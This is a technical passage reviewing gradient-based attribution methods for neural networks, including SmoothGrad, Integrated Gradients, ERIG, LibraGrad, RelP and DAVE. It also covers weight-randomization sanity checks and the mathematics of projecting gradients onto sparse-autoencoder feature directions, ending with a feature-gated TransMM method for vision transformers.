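A variant of SmoothGrad averages the absolute values of the derivatives, and the result is generally not the gradient of any model. For s = ab, the signed average is (b, a), which is the gradient of s. In the absolute version, the first score is the average of |b + r| and the second is the average of |a + r|, where r is the added noise. If these were the derivatives of a model, the first would change with b at the same rate as the second changes with a, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. But at a = 1 and b = −1, increasing b lowers the first score, while increasing a raises the second.

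The absolute version also can't cancel fluctuations. If a derivative is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

### Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad only looks at inputs close to the original, so it does little about saturation when the output is flat over a wide region. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline v, such as a black image, to the input:

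IG_i(u) = (u_i − v_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂u_i (v + t(u − v)) dt.

IG's main attraction is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to s(u) − s(v). By the chain rule, the terms inside the integral add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. On the saturated curve 1 − e^(−5x), IG with a baseline of zero gives x a score of 0.993, where the plain gradient gave 0.034.

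Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For s = 2a + bc at (1, 3, 2), IG with a baseline of zero gives (2, 3, 3), which adds up to the score of 8. With the baseline (0, 3, 0), it gives (2, 0, 6), which also adds up to 8. Here b gets zero because it equals its baseline value. Similarly, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network recognised the object by its blackness. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image, but none is correct in general.

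IG also assumes that the network behaves sensibly on the dimmed images along the line, and it needs many gradients to approximate the integral. Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps on seven vision transformers, and IG's scores still missed the correct total by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input. They prove that no fixed number of steps can avoid this error in general. Despite the extra computation, IG averaged 32.1 on their deletion test of faithfulness, only slightly better than gradient times input.

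### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

At each step along the line from baseline to input, the output changes by some amount Δs, which a path method divides among the inputs. IG divides it roughly in proportion to each derivative times the distance that input moves. A later method, IDGI, uses the squared derivatives. Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), from Myana and colleagues, uses a softmax of the squared derivatives:

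w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ),

and the score for input i is the sum of w_i × Δs over all steps. These are the most even weights possible (those with maximum entropy) that still put a required amount of weight on sensitive inputs. Because they add up to 1 at every step, the scores always add up to the total change in output.

The temperature τ controls how even the weights are. If the derivatives at one step are (2, 1, 0), IDGI's weights are (0.8, 0.2, 0), and ERIG's with τ = 3 are about (0.61, 0.23, 0.16). The third input still gets 16% of the change, even though it has no effect on the output at this step. When all the squared derivatives are much smaller than τ, every weight is close to 1/N for N inputs, and the map is nearly uniform, with small variations that follow a squared-gradient map.

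Myana and colleagues prove a decomposition theorem about what happens when the input moves by a small amount η. To first order, the change in the map has two parts:

- **Model response**, from changes in Δs with the weights fixed. Its length is at most (L_f + ½L_gΓ)‖η‖.
- **Weight variation**, from changes in the weights with Δs fixed. Its length is at most L_f²L_gΓ‖η‖/(2τ).

Here L_f is the largest rate at which the output can change, L_g is the largest rate at which the gradient can change, and Γ is the length of the path. Raising τ lowers the second bound without affecting the first. A ReLU network's gradient jumps, so L_g doesn't exist and the theorem applies only to the blurred model s_σ from the SmoothGrad calculation.

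The theorem guarantees stability but not accuracy. As τ grows without limit, the weights become equal and the second part disappears, along with all information about which inputs mattered. The constants are also too hard to compute to find the best τ from the theorem, so Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 by experiment.

They compared ERIG with other methods on six ImageNet networks, and the table shows their results for one of these, ViT-Base. Overlap measures how well the map matches the outline of the object. The stability measure is a variant of relative input stability (RIS) that divides the change in the map by the length of the whole map, instead of dividing each score's change by that score. LINV is the negative base-10 logarithm of the estimated noise variance in the map.

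| Method | Insertion (higher is more faithful) | Deletion (lower is more faithful) | Overlap (higher is better) | RIS (lower is more stable) | LINV (higher is less noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.054 | 20.6 | 7.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| IDGI | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.007 | 15.9 | 10.2 |
| ERIG | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.120 | 4.9 | 19.3 |

ERIG is far more stable than IDGI but about equally faithful. Across all six networks and three faithfulness measures, its average lead over the strongest alternative was 0.44%.

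Myana and colleagues report that ERIG is about 55 times more stable than the next-best method on average, but that average depends heavily on two measures that don't adjust for the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 would make any map look 1,000 times more stable on those measures and would raise its LINV by 6, without changing the picture. On RIS, which does adjust for scale, ERIG beat the next-best method by a factor of 1.4 to 13. But an even background also improves a map's RIS, because it increases the map's overall magnitude without making it change more. On a dataset of pet photographs, however, ERIG had the worst RIS of six methods on one vision transformer, at 26.0 against 10.2 for IG.

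ERIG takes about 25% longer per step than IG, and Myana and colleagues used 200 steps for both. ERIG still depends on the baseline. Replacing the black baseline with random noise cut the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 on the EVA-02 network but hardly changed it on ResNet101.

### Correcting the backward pass

LibraGrad, the set of corrections that Mehri and colleagues used to test their diagnosis, needs only one backward pass. RelP, a method for language models, uses most of the same rules.

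| Operation | Rule in the backward pass | LibraGrad | RelP experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Treat the standard deviation as a constant | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth activation, x × gate(x) | Treat the gate as a constant | Yes | Yes |
| Product of two branches | Halve the gradient of each branch | Yes | Where the model has them |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants | Yes | No |

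For the product of 2x and 3x at x = 1, halving reduces the derivative from 12 to 6, which matches the output.

On the seven vision transformers, the corrections raised gradient times input from 30.7 to 45.1 on the deletion test, compared with 32.1 for IG with 50 steps. They raised FullGrad+, which sums gradient times activation over all layers and includes the networks' constant offsets, from 40.6 to 64.2. The X-ray results are one exception to the improvement that Mehri and colleagues call universal. Another is DeiT3, where the corrections lowered GradCAM+ from 60.3 to 46.7 on a test of how well the map picks out the labelled object.

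The rules require a choice about how to share the credit for a product. Mehri and colleagues prove that multiplying the two branches' gradients by any constants that add up to 1 preserves the correct total. If bc = 6, the scores (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6) are all complete, so completeness can't justify choosing equal shares. Treating the attention weights as constants is also a choice, and it gives no credit to a patch that matters only because it directs the network's attention to another patch.

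### Testing the corrections in language models

In a language model, we can check an attribution without blanking anything out. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. This is accurate but requires a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once with a gradient:

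estimated change = (x_patch − x)·g,

where x_patch is the activation from the second prompt. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace g with a vector of coefficients from the corrected backward pass. The name is short for relevance patching, after layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method that supplied the rules. RelP costs the same as attribution patching, two forward passes and one backward pass.

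They tested both methods on sentences such as "After B and A went to the shop, B gave a book to A", with names in place of the letters. The model has to predict the final name. Each prompt is paired with a second one that swaps the two people. Across 100 such pairs, they correlated each method's estimates with the true effects from activation patching. MLP layers process each position separately, between the attention steps.

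| Model | Residual stream, gradient / RelP | Attention outputs, gradient / RelP | MLP outputs, gradient / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. This is stronger evidence than the image results because activation patching measures exactly what the scores are supposed to predict. In GPT-2 Large, the gradient's estimates for MLP outputs were useless, and new rules for LayerNorm and activation functions were enough to fix them. But the experiment covers only one simple task, and RelP's estimates were much less accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

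RelP can also score SAE features, so a corrected backward pass and a dictionary can be used together. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find the features responsible for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small model. The sets of features it found were about as faithful as those from IG with ten steps. The researchers also ran the search on individual neurons, which helps show what the features add.

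### DAVE

*DAVE* combines a corrected backward pass with averaging. It starts from the two-part gradient described earlier. For a layer F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is the effective transformation, the two parts are:

derivative of F = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) applied to X.

The method keeps the first part and drops the second as unstable. For example, F(x) = x² can be written as L(x)x with L(x) = x. At x = 3, the derivative is 6, and each part contributes 3. Multiplying the first part by x gives 9, which equals the output. For attention, LayerNorm and activation functions, this amounts to LibraGrad's trick of treating the input-dependent factor as a constant.

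The remaining map often shows a grid that follows the borders of the patches. To remove it, DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates it back. It repeats this 50 times, averages the maps and multiplies by the pixel values:

DAVE(u) = u ⊙ E[R⁻¹ W(R(u + r))],

where R is a random rotation, W is the effective transformation of the whole network, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The assumption is that genuine evidence rotates with the image, while artefacts of the architecture stay in place.

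DAVE's highest-scoring location fell on the right object 60.2% of the time on ViT-B, compared with 32.7% for gradient times input, 34.3% for SmoothGrad, 39.9% for IG and 58.4% for the best competitor. On DeiT-III, DAVE scored 65.8% and the best competitor 53.8%. However, an older propagation method did better on ViT-B at keeping attribution inside the object's bounding box, placing 80.8% of the total there compared with DAVE's 78.6%.

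These tests measure where the map points, but a network can also use the background, so they don't directly test faithfulness. The direct evidence comes from removing pixels from lowest score to highest on two models, where the predicted class's probability fell more slowly with DAVE than with the other methods. The comparison leaves out LibraGrad, which needs about a fiftieth of DAVE's computation, so we can't tell how much DAVE's averaging adds to the corrected gradient.

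### When a smoother map is less true

Smoothing can make a map worse at predicting what the network does. On all six of Myana and colleagues' networks, SmoothGrad's maps were less noisy than IG's by LINV but less faithful on all three measures. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since removing scattered pixels can lower the score by itself. But that bias can't explain ERIG's results, because ERIG's maps were even less noisy than SmoothGrad's and scored much better on faithfulness.

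A map that outlines the object isn't necessarily more faithful either. Myana and colleagues tried a signed version of ERIG, which multiplies each weight by the sign of the derivative so that effects with no consistent direction cancel out. On ViT-Base, overlap with the object rose from 0.120 to 0.184, but the insertion score fell from 0.69 to 0.41. They suggest the signed version cancels the effects of background pixels that the network responds to.

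VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the input instead of the mean. Seo and colleagues found that its maps are particularly sparse, but they also proved that the gradient drops out of the formula, leaving only higher-order derivatives. In a linear model, where the gradient is constant, VarGrad gives every input a score of zero, so the map has no noise but also no information about which inputs matter.

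The grid patterns that DAVE removes raise the same problem. According to the paper, they contribute to the model's behaviour but are too similar across images to help explain a single prediction. Removing them makes sense for someone who wants to know why an image got its label, but not for someone checking whether the network is sensitive to patch borders, because the cleaned map no longer shows the grid.

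### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test for maps that look good but don't depend on the model. The weights contain what a network learned in training, so replacing them with random values should change the map. For the linear model s = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the gradient.

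The test has two forms. The first randomizes the weights of the whole network, either all at once or in a cascade, layer after layer. The second randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. In both, we compare the new map with the original, for example by the rank correlation of their scores. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

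The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps didn't depend on the model's parameters. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU, which gives crisp pictures of edges. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by a coarse heatmap from a late layer.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later reran the sanity checks and found that every tested method that doesn't modify the gradients was sensitive to the weights. For IG on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

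LibraGrad, RelP and DAVE all modify the backward pass, so we can't assume that result holds for them. Mehri and colleagues tested faithfulness, completeness and overlap with the object, but none of these tests can replace randomizing the weights. RelP has better support, since a method that didn't depend on the weights would be unlikely to match the measured effects of patching so closely.

A method can fail the test even if its maps depend on the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result varies with the images and the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, any map has little else to highlight, so maps from a trained and a random network can look alike. The paper introduced images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant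 object when the network was trained and gave visibly different maps when it was random. Both methods passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

Passing the randomization test is also weak evidence of accuracy. According to the 2021 rerun, random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, and the test's outcome depends on how one randomizes the weights. A noisy map can therefore change completely for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. A method that used the weights as the seed of a random number generator would pass perfectly, because any change to the weights would produce an entirely new map. Researchers have since applied the randomization idea to SAEs by training them on networks with random weights.

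## What happens mathematically when a gradient is projected onto feature directions?

Researchers use the word "projection" for several calculations that combine a gradient with an SAE's dictionary. Only some of them change the gradient, so whether projection can remove noise depends on the calculation.

### Four operations called projection

The earlier dictionary has three directions in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore the small error from the sparsity penalty, the SAE rebuilds the activation x = (3, 4) as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), so the feature strengths are f = (0, 0, 5). Suppose the gradient is g = (1, 2).

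| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the gradient along each feature | Dᵀg | (1, 2, 2.2) |
| Rebuild a gradient from the readings | DDᵀg | (2.32, 3.76) |
| Project orthogonally onto the span of the active features | Pg | (1.32, 1.76) |
| Weight each reading by its feature's strength | (Dᵀg)_k f_k | (0, 0, 11) |

By the chain rule, the readings Dᵀg are the derivatives of the score with respect to the feature values f_k. If f_k rises by a small amount δ and the other features stay fixed, the activation x moves by δd_k and the score changes by δ(d_k·g). In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) obtain these derivatives by replacing x in the model's forward pass with the sum of the feature terms f_k d_k, the decoder's offset and the reconstruction error. This sum equals x, so the output stays the same, but an ordinary backward pass now computes a derivative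 for every f_k.

Rebuilding the gradient means multiplying each feature direction by its reading and adding the results. This generally doesn't return the original gradient, because the features overlap. In the example, the other two features together already rebuild g, and the feature (0.6, 0.8) adds the part of g along its own direction a second time. DDᵀ doubles that part and leaves the part perpendicular to it unchanged.

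Orthogonal projection finds the vector closest to g among all weighted sums of the active features. If the active features are linearly independent and form the columns of a matrix A, this vector is Pg, where P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. Only this operation is a projection in the mathematical sense, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

The weighted reading estimates how far the score would fall if we removed one feature. Unlike the readings and the rebuilt gradient, it doesn't depend on the directions' lengths. Doubling d_k and halving f_k doubles the reading but leaves the activation and the weighted reading unchanged. SAE designs usually avoid this ambiguity by giving every direction length 1, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does. Like any first-order estimate, a weighted reading can be wrong about the effect of removing a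 feature completely, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating high scores as a shortlist to check by ablation or patching.

### The summed score uses the raw gradient

Šula adds up the weighted readings to get one score per image patch. Writing out the sum shows what it measures:

Σ_k (Dᵀg)_k f_k = Σ_k (d_k·g) f_k = g · Σ_k f_k d_k = g·Df.

The result is the dot product of the raw gradient g and the rebuilt activation Df. The SAE replaces x with Df but leaves g exactly as the backward pass produced it, although Šula expects the projection to separate signal from noise. We could get the same score directly from g and Df, two vectors of d entries, without the K readings. Unlike g·x alone, the readings show which features contributed to the score, but a heatmap of the sums doesn't use that information.

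Since x = Df + b_dec + e, the summed score differs from gradient times activation by

g·x − g·Df = g·b_dec + g·e.

*Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, which uses the same score, leaves the decoder's offset, b_dec, out of the reconstruction. Its error term therefore includes b_dec as well as whatever the SAE failed to learn. Marks and colleagues separate the two and score only the error, so their scores add up to g·x minus g·b_dec.

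*Feature-Gradient Gating* attributes the missing part to gradient directions "orthogonal to learned SAE features", which isn't true in general. When the dictionary spans the whole space, as 49,152 features in 768 dimensions normally do, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. The error can also lie exactly along an active feature. In the example with α = 0.4, the sparsity penalty lowered the feature's strength from 5 to 4.8 and left an error of (0.12, 0.16), which points along the feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8). With g = (1, 2), the summed score falls from 11 to 10.56, and the missing 0.44 is g·e.

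This shrinkage may be a minor problem in practice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an ablation of the gated SAE, a design that avoids shrinkage. Most of the improvement in fidelity came from better feature directions, and only a small part came from removing shrinkage.

Leaving out the offset can remove one kind of noise. If b is 1 in every training example, the functions 3a + 10(b − 1) and 3a − 10(b − 1) fit the data equally well. But gradient times activation is 3a + 10 for the first and 3a − 10 for the second, because their slopes in b differ, and the training data doesn't constrain that slope. An SAE can store the constant 1 in its offset, and leaving the offset out makes the score 3a for both functions. Subtracting the average activation from x would also remove this noise, without using any features.

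Normalization can add another difference. *Feature-Gradient Gating* applies LayerNorm to each activation before encoding it. Let m be the mean of the activation's entries and q their standard deviation. Unless the calculation reverses this step afterwards, Df approximates the normalized activation, and even a perfect reconstruction gives

(g·x − m Σ_i g_i) / q

instead of g·x. Because q varies from patch to patch, this can change the order of the patches in the heatmap.

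The identity also shows what two of Šula's ablations compute. The gradient-only variant adds up the readings without weighting them, which gives g·Σ_k d_k. This measures the gradient along the sum of all the feature directions, which is the same for every patch. The activation-only variant adds up the strengths f_k without using the gradient, so it gives a patch the same score for "dog" as for "cat".

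### Denoising or lost signal

Whether replacing x with Df helps depends on how the discarded part of the activation affects the model's output. For example, if x = (2, 0.1), g = (1, 5), and the only active feature is (1, 0), with strength 2 and no offset, then gradient times activation is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while the SAE score is 2. The missing 0.5 comes from the error, (0, 0.1), whose second coordinate is multiplied by a derivative of 5.

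Two different models could produce these numbers. Call the entries of the activation a and b.

| Model | Gradient at (2, 0.1) | Actual fall when x goes to zero | g·x | SAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 5·max(0, b − 0.09) | (1, 5) | 2.05 | 2.5 | 2 |
| a + 5b | (1, 5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the first model, the slope of 5 applies only to the last hundredth of b, so g·x greatly overstates the contribution of b, and dropping that term brings the score closer to the true effect. In the second, the slope stays at 5 all the way down to b = 0, so the SAE score omits a fifth of the effect. The activation, the gradient and the dictionary are the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the two models from the SAE calculation. We would have to change b and measure the output.

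A reconstruction can be close to x and still miss much of the score. In this example, the squared length of the error e is only 0.25% of that of x, but g·e is 20% of g·x. For given lengths of g and e, g·e is largest when the two point the same way, and it then equals the product of their lengths. Marks and colleagues report that errors account for 1–15% of the variance of the activations in their SAEs, which doesn't tightly limit the errors' share of a score.

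There is reason to expect some real signal in the error. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Features that Make a Difference* that standard SAE training considers only activation values, not their effects on later computation. This biases SAEs toward neglecting features that have small activations but strongly influence the output, like b in the second model. Their alternative, the gradient SAE, also uses gradients to choose which features are active. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions better preserve the network's original performance.

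### How much random noise survives

To calculate how much noise each operation removes, we can treat the unwanted part of a gradient as random. Let g = g₀ + n, where g₀ is the part we want and n is noise. The simplest assumption is that the d entries of n are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², which makes the noise isotropic, or equally strong in every direction.

Projecting the gradient onto d_k gives a value whose noise is d_k·n. The variance of that noise is σ² times the squared length of d_k. For a direction of length 1 this is σ², the same as for a single entry of the original gradient, so the projection doesn't reduce the noise.

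The noise in different readings is correlated because the same noise vector affects them all. The covariance between readings j and k is σ²(d_j·d_k), and the full covariance matrix is σ²DᵀD. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the correlation is 0.6. If both features have strength 1, the noise in their summed score has variance 3.2σ², compared with 2σ² if the readings were independent.

For any set of strengths f, the noise in the summed score is n·Df, which has variance σ²‖Df‖², while the noise in gradient times activation has variance σ²‖x‖². Projection therefore reduces the variance only to the extent that Df is shorter than x. In the example with x = (2, 0.1), the variance falls from 4.01σ² to 4σ².

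More generally, suppose we subtract the offset from x and the SAE rebuilds 95% of the squared length of what remains, with an error at right angles to the rebuilt part. The noise variance then falls by 5% and its standard deviation by about 2.5%. The better the SAE rebuilds activations, the less isotropic noise it removes from the score. It can remove a much larger share of the noise only if the noise is concentrated in the directions it fails to rebuild.

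Orthogonal projection appears to remove far more noise. Suppose the active features span k of the d dimensions. We can rotate the axes so that k of them lie in that span. Isotropic noise is still isotropic after the rotation, and the projection keeps k of its entries and sets the rest to zero. It therefore keeps k/d of the noise, or about 10% for 78 independent features in 768 dimensions. If the active features span the whole space, the projection leaves every gradient unchanged.

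The average numbers of active features in *Feature-Gradient Gating* include examples of both situations. The table lists these averages for the layers the paper selected, all of which have 768 dimensions. The table is based on the assumption that the active features overlap as little as possible.

| Images | Layer | Average active features | Noise that orthogonal projection would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
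| ImageNet | 3 | 78 | 10% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 157 | 20% |
| ImageNet | 9 | 1,053 | 100% |
| Endoscopy | 3 | 825 | 100% |
| Endoscopy | 4 | 814 | 100% |
| Endoscopy | 6 | 766 | over 99% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 1,036 | 100% |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 1,147 | 100% |
| Chest X-rays | 4 | 1,401 | 100% |

Even at ImageNet's layer 3, the noise reduction applies to the gradient vector, not to the score. The score, gradient times activation, depends only on the part of the gradient along x. Projecting first gives (Pg)·x, which equals g·(Px) because P is symmetric, and its noise variance is σ²‖Px‖². If the active features rebuild x well, Px is almost as long as x, and nearly all the noise in the score remains. With x = (2, 0.1) and the active feature (1, 0), the projection halves the total noise variance of the gradient but lowers that of the score by only 0.25%.

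### Conditioning

DDᵀ can act as a filter even when the dictionary spans the whole space, because it may stretch some directions more than others. It multiplies the gradient's component along each left singular vector of D by the square of the corresponding singular value. These squares are the eigenvalues of DDᵀ.

If every direction has length 1, the eigenvalues of DDᵀ add up to the number of features, K. With 49,152 features in 768 dimensions, they average 64, so a typical singular value of D is 8. If the directions are random, random matrix theory implies that nearly all the singular values lie between √(K/d) − 1 and √(K/d) + 1, which is 7 to 9 here. DDᵀ then multiplies every part of the gradient by something between 49 and 81. The cosine between DDᵀg and g is about 0.99, so the rebuilt gradient is nearly a scaled-up copy of the original.

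A random dictionary is this even only because it has many more directions than dimensions. With 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the singular values range from about 0 to 2, and rebuilding the gradient nearly erases some parts of it. A tight frame is the other extreme, where DDᵀ is an exact multiple of the identity. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, for which DDᵀg is exactly 1.5g.

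Learned dictionaries are less even than random ones. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 directions on DINOv2, a vision transformer with 768-dimensional activations. The dictionary's singular values fell off more sharply than those of random directions. Their training forced each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which may have added to the unevenness.

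Dictionaries for language models show a similar pattern. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that the 100 largest eigenvalues of the covariance of decoder directions roughly followed a power law in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2b. The slope was −0.47 in layer 12, which makes the largest eigenvalue about 9 times the hundredth, and about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24, which makes it about 3 times the hundredth. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found steeper slopes, from −0.54 to −0.72, in three SAEs of different sizes. If the law holds over the first hundred eigenvalues, the largest is between 12 and 28 times the hundredth in those SAEs. A covariance leaves out the average direction, which DDᵀ includes, so these ratios are only a guide to the eigenvalues of DDᵀ.

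Pairwise overlaps are a poor guide to conditioning. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that in standard SAEs the entries of DᵀD cluster sharply around zero, so most pairs of features are nearly at right angles. But DᵀD and DDᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and many tiny overlaps can add up to a very uneven filter. With 49,152 features in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap has a minimum of 0.036, when all the eigenvalues are equal, and is still only 0.051 when their standard deviation equals their mean.

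Fel and colleagues suggest that the unevenness arises because SAEs minimize squared error, so training places more features in directions where activations vary a lot. If so, rebuilding a gradient strengthens those directions and weakens the ones where activations vary little. This could suppress arbitrary slopes that training never constrained, but it would also suppress the small, influential features that Olmo and colleagues describe. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the activations would have a similar effect without an SAE.

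Šula's score does not reconstruct the gradient, so the conditioning of D affects it only through the feature strengths. Suppose the encoder projects the activation onto each direction and sets negative values to zero, so that f = ReLU(Dᵀx). *Feature-Gradient Gating* starts training from an encoder of this form. With 49,152 random directions, about half the features are active and Df is close to 32x (the cosine between Df and x is about 0.985). The summed score is then roughly 32 times g·x, though the approximation is worse when g and x are nearly orthogonal. A wide random dictionary can therefore nearly reproduce gradient times activation without any training.

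Shuffling the columns of a learned dictionary D leaves DDᵀ, and therefore its conditioning, unchanged. But if the strengths f stay in their old order, they multiply the wrong directions, and Df no longer rebuilds the activation.

### Transpose or pseudo-inverse

Replacing Dᵀ with the pseudo-inverse, D⁺ = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹, avoids the distortion in DDᵀg. If the dictionary spans the whole space, the coefficients D⁺g rebuild g exactly, and they have the smallest Euclidean norm of all coefficients that do so. In the three-feature example, they are (0.34, 1.12, 1.1), and adding up the directions with these weights returns (1, 2).

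For attribution, however, the transpose is correct. If the model is linear near the activation, removing the feature (0.6, 0.8), which has strength 5, lowers the score by 11. The transpose gives 2.2 × 5 = 11. The pseudo-inverse gives 1.1 × 5 = 5.5 because it splits the attribution with two inactive features. In the terms Guo and colleagues use, the edit is −5 times the feature's direction, and its effect is the dot product of that edit with g. The transpose is still correct when features overlap, because changing one feature also moves the activation partly along the others.

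The pseudo-inverse can also amplify noise. If D has a singular value s, the transpose multiplies the noise in the corresponding direction by s, while the pseudo-inverse divides it by s, making it ten times larger when s = 0.1. The usual remedy, ridge regularization, adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue of DDᵀ before inverting it. This limits the amplification to 1/(2√λ), but the resulting coefficients no longer reconstruct g exactly.

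In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) prove a related bound for leverage, a feature's pseudo-inverse reading when the gradient points exactly along it. With ridge parameter λ, a feature's leverage changes by at most about 0.65/√λ times the size of a change in the dictionary. They tested this on toy models and synthetic dictionaries.

The pseudo-inverse is more suitable for a different task, working out which features make up a gradient. Suppose g is a sum of all 49,152 directions with unrelated weights of +1 or −1, and we want to recover those weights. Each reading contains the feature's own weight plus cross-talk from all the others. With the transpose and random directions, the cross-talk has a variance of about 64, compared with 1 for the weight itself. Borobia and colleagues prove that the pseudo-inverse, rescaled so that each feature's own weight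 counts fully, has the least cross-talk of any linear method. But they also prove a lower limit that depends only on K and d. Because there are 64 times as many features as dimensions here, no linear method can reduce the average cross-talk variance below 63.

They compared 40 released decoder matrices, 24 of them from SAEs, with this limit. Random dictionaries of the same shapes came within 0.05% of it, but the released matrices exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%, even with the best linear readout. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy of one language model exceeded it by only 0.4% to 0.7%, so the excess seems to come mostly from what the model had learned, although this comparison used only one model.

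A dictionary can be close to the limit and still be bad. Borobia and colleagues describe one made of several copies of the same set of perpendicular axes. It reaches the limit exactly and is perfectly conditioned, yet no method can tell a feature from its copies.

The weights are much easier to recover if the gradient is a sum of only a few features. With 20 random directions instead of 49,152, the variance of the cross-talk falls to about 0.025, and even the transpose recovers the weights well. But standard SAE training rewards sparse descriptions of activations, not of gradients, so a few features may not add up to the gradient.

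## Does the projection improve attributions in image models?

When Šula added feature scores to an existing attribution method for vision transformers, the method's average results improved on all three faithfulness measures and all three datasets. Šula concludes that the improvement depends on what the learned features mean, but the experiment doesn't establish this because its control, a shuffled dictionary, removes more than the features' meaning.

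The work exists in three versions, of which Šula's thesis (January 2026) is the fullest. Its project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025), gives the results as they stood before the defence. Šula and two advisers, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Bayar Menzat, also published a short paper, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, at the CVPR workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026). The paper uses the same method, but with differently trained autoencoders and some different layers.

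### TransMM

Šula starts from TransMM, a method from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. TransMM builds a heatmap from a transformer's attention weights. In every layer, each position takes information from the others, and the attention weights set how much it takes from each. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

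The weights alone are a poor guide to importance, because a network can attend strongly to a patch that counts against the class. TransMM therefore multiplies each weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A).

Suppose the class token gives two patches weights of 0.6 and 0.2 in one head, and 0.1 and 0.5 in another. If the derivatives are 0.5 and −1 in the first head, and 1 and 2 in the second, the products are 0.3 and −0.2 in the first head, and 0.1 and 1 in the second. Setting −0.2 to zero and averaging across the heads gives 0.2 for the first patch and 0.5 for the second.

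To follow information through several layers, TransMM keeps a matrix R. The entry in row i and column j estimates how much position i has received from input patch j. R starts as the identity matrix, because each position initially holds only its own patch. Each layer then updates it:

R ← R + ĀR.

The first term represents the skip connection. The second adds what attention brings in from other positions, including what they had already accumulated. After the last layer, the class token's row of R is the heatmap.

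Wu and colleagues found with their SaCo measure that attention-based maps are much more faithful when they use gradients and combine several layers. TransMM does both, but it doesn't account for how the MLP layers change each vector between attention steps, so a second source of information could improve its maps.

### From feature scores to gates

Šula supplies that information as a gate, a number for each patch that strengthens or weakens it in Ā. The calculation at a chosen layer has four steps:

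1. The SAE encodes the activation at each patch t into feature strengths f_t.
2. A backward pass gives the gradient g_t. The sum of the weighted readings described earlier, which equals g_t·Df_t, is the patch's score, s_t.
3. Normalization compares each score with the others in the same image: ŝ_t = (s_t − median) / (1.4826 × MAD). MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median.
4. The gate is w_t = c_max^tanh(κŝ_t), which always lies between 1/c_max and c_max. The constant κ controls how quickly the gate approaches those limits.

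The method then multiplies column t of Ā by w_t, leaves the class token's column alone, and continues with TransMM as usual.

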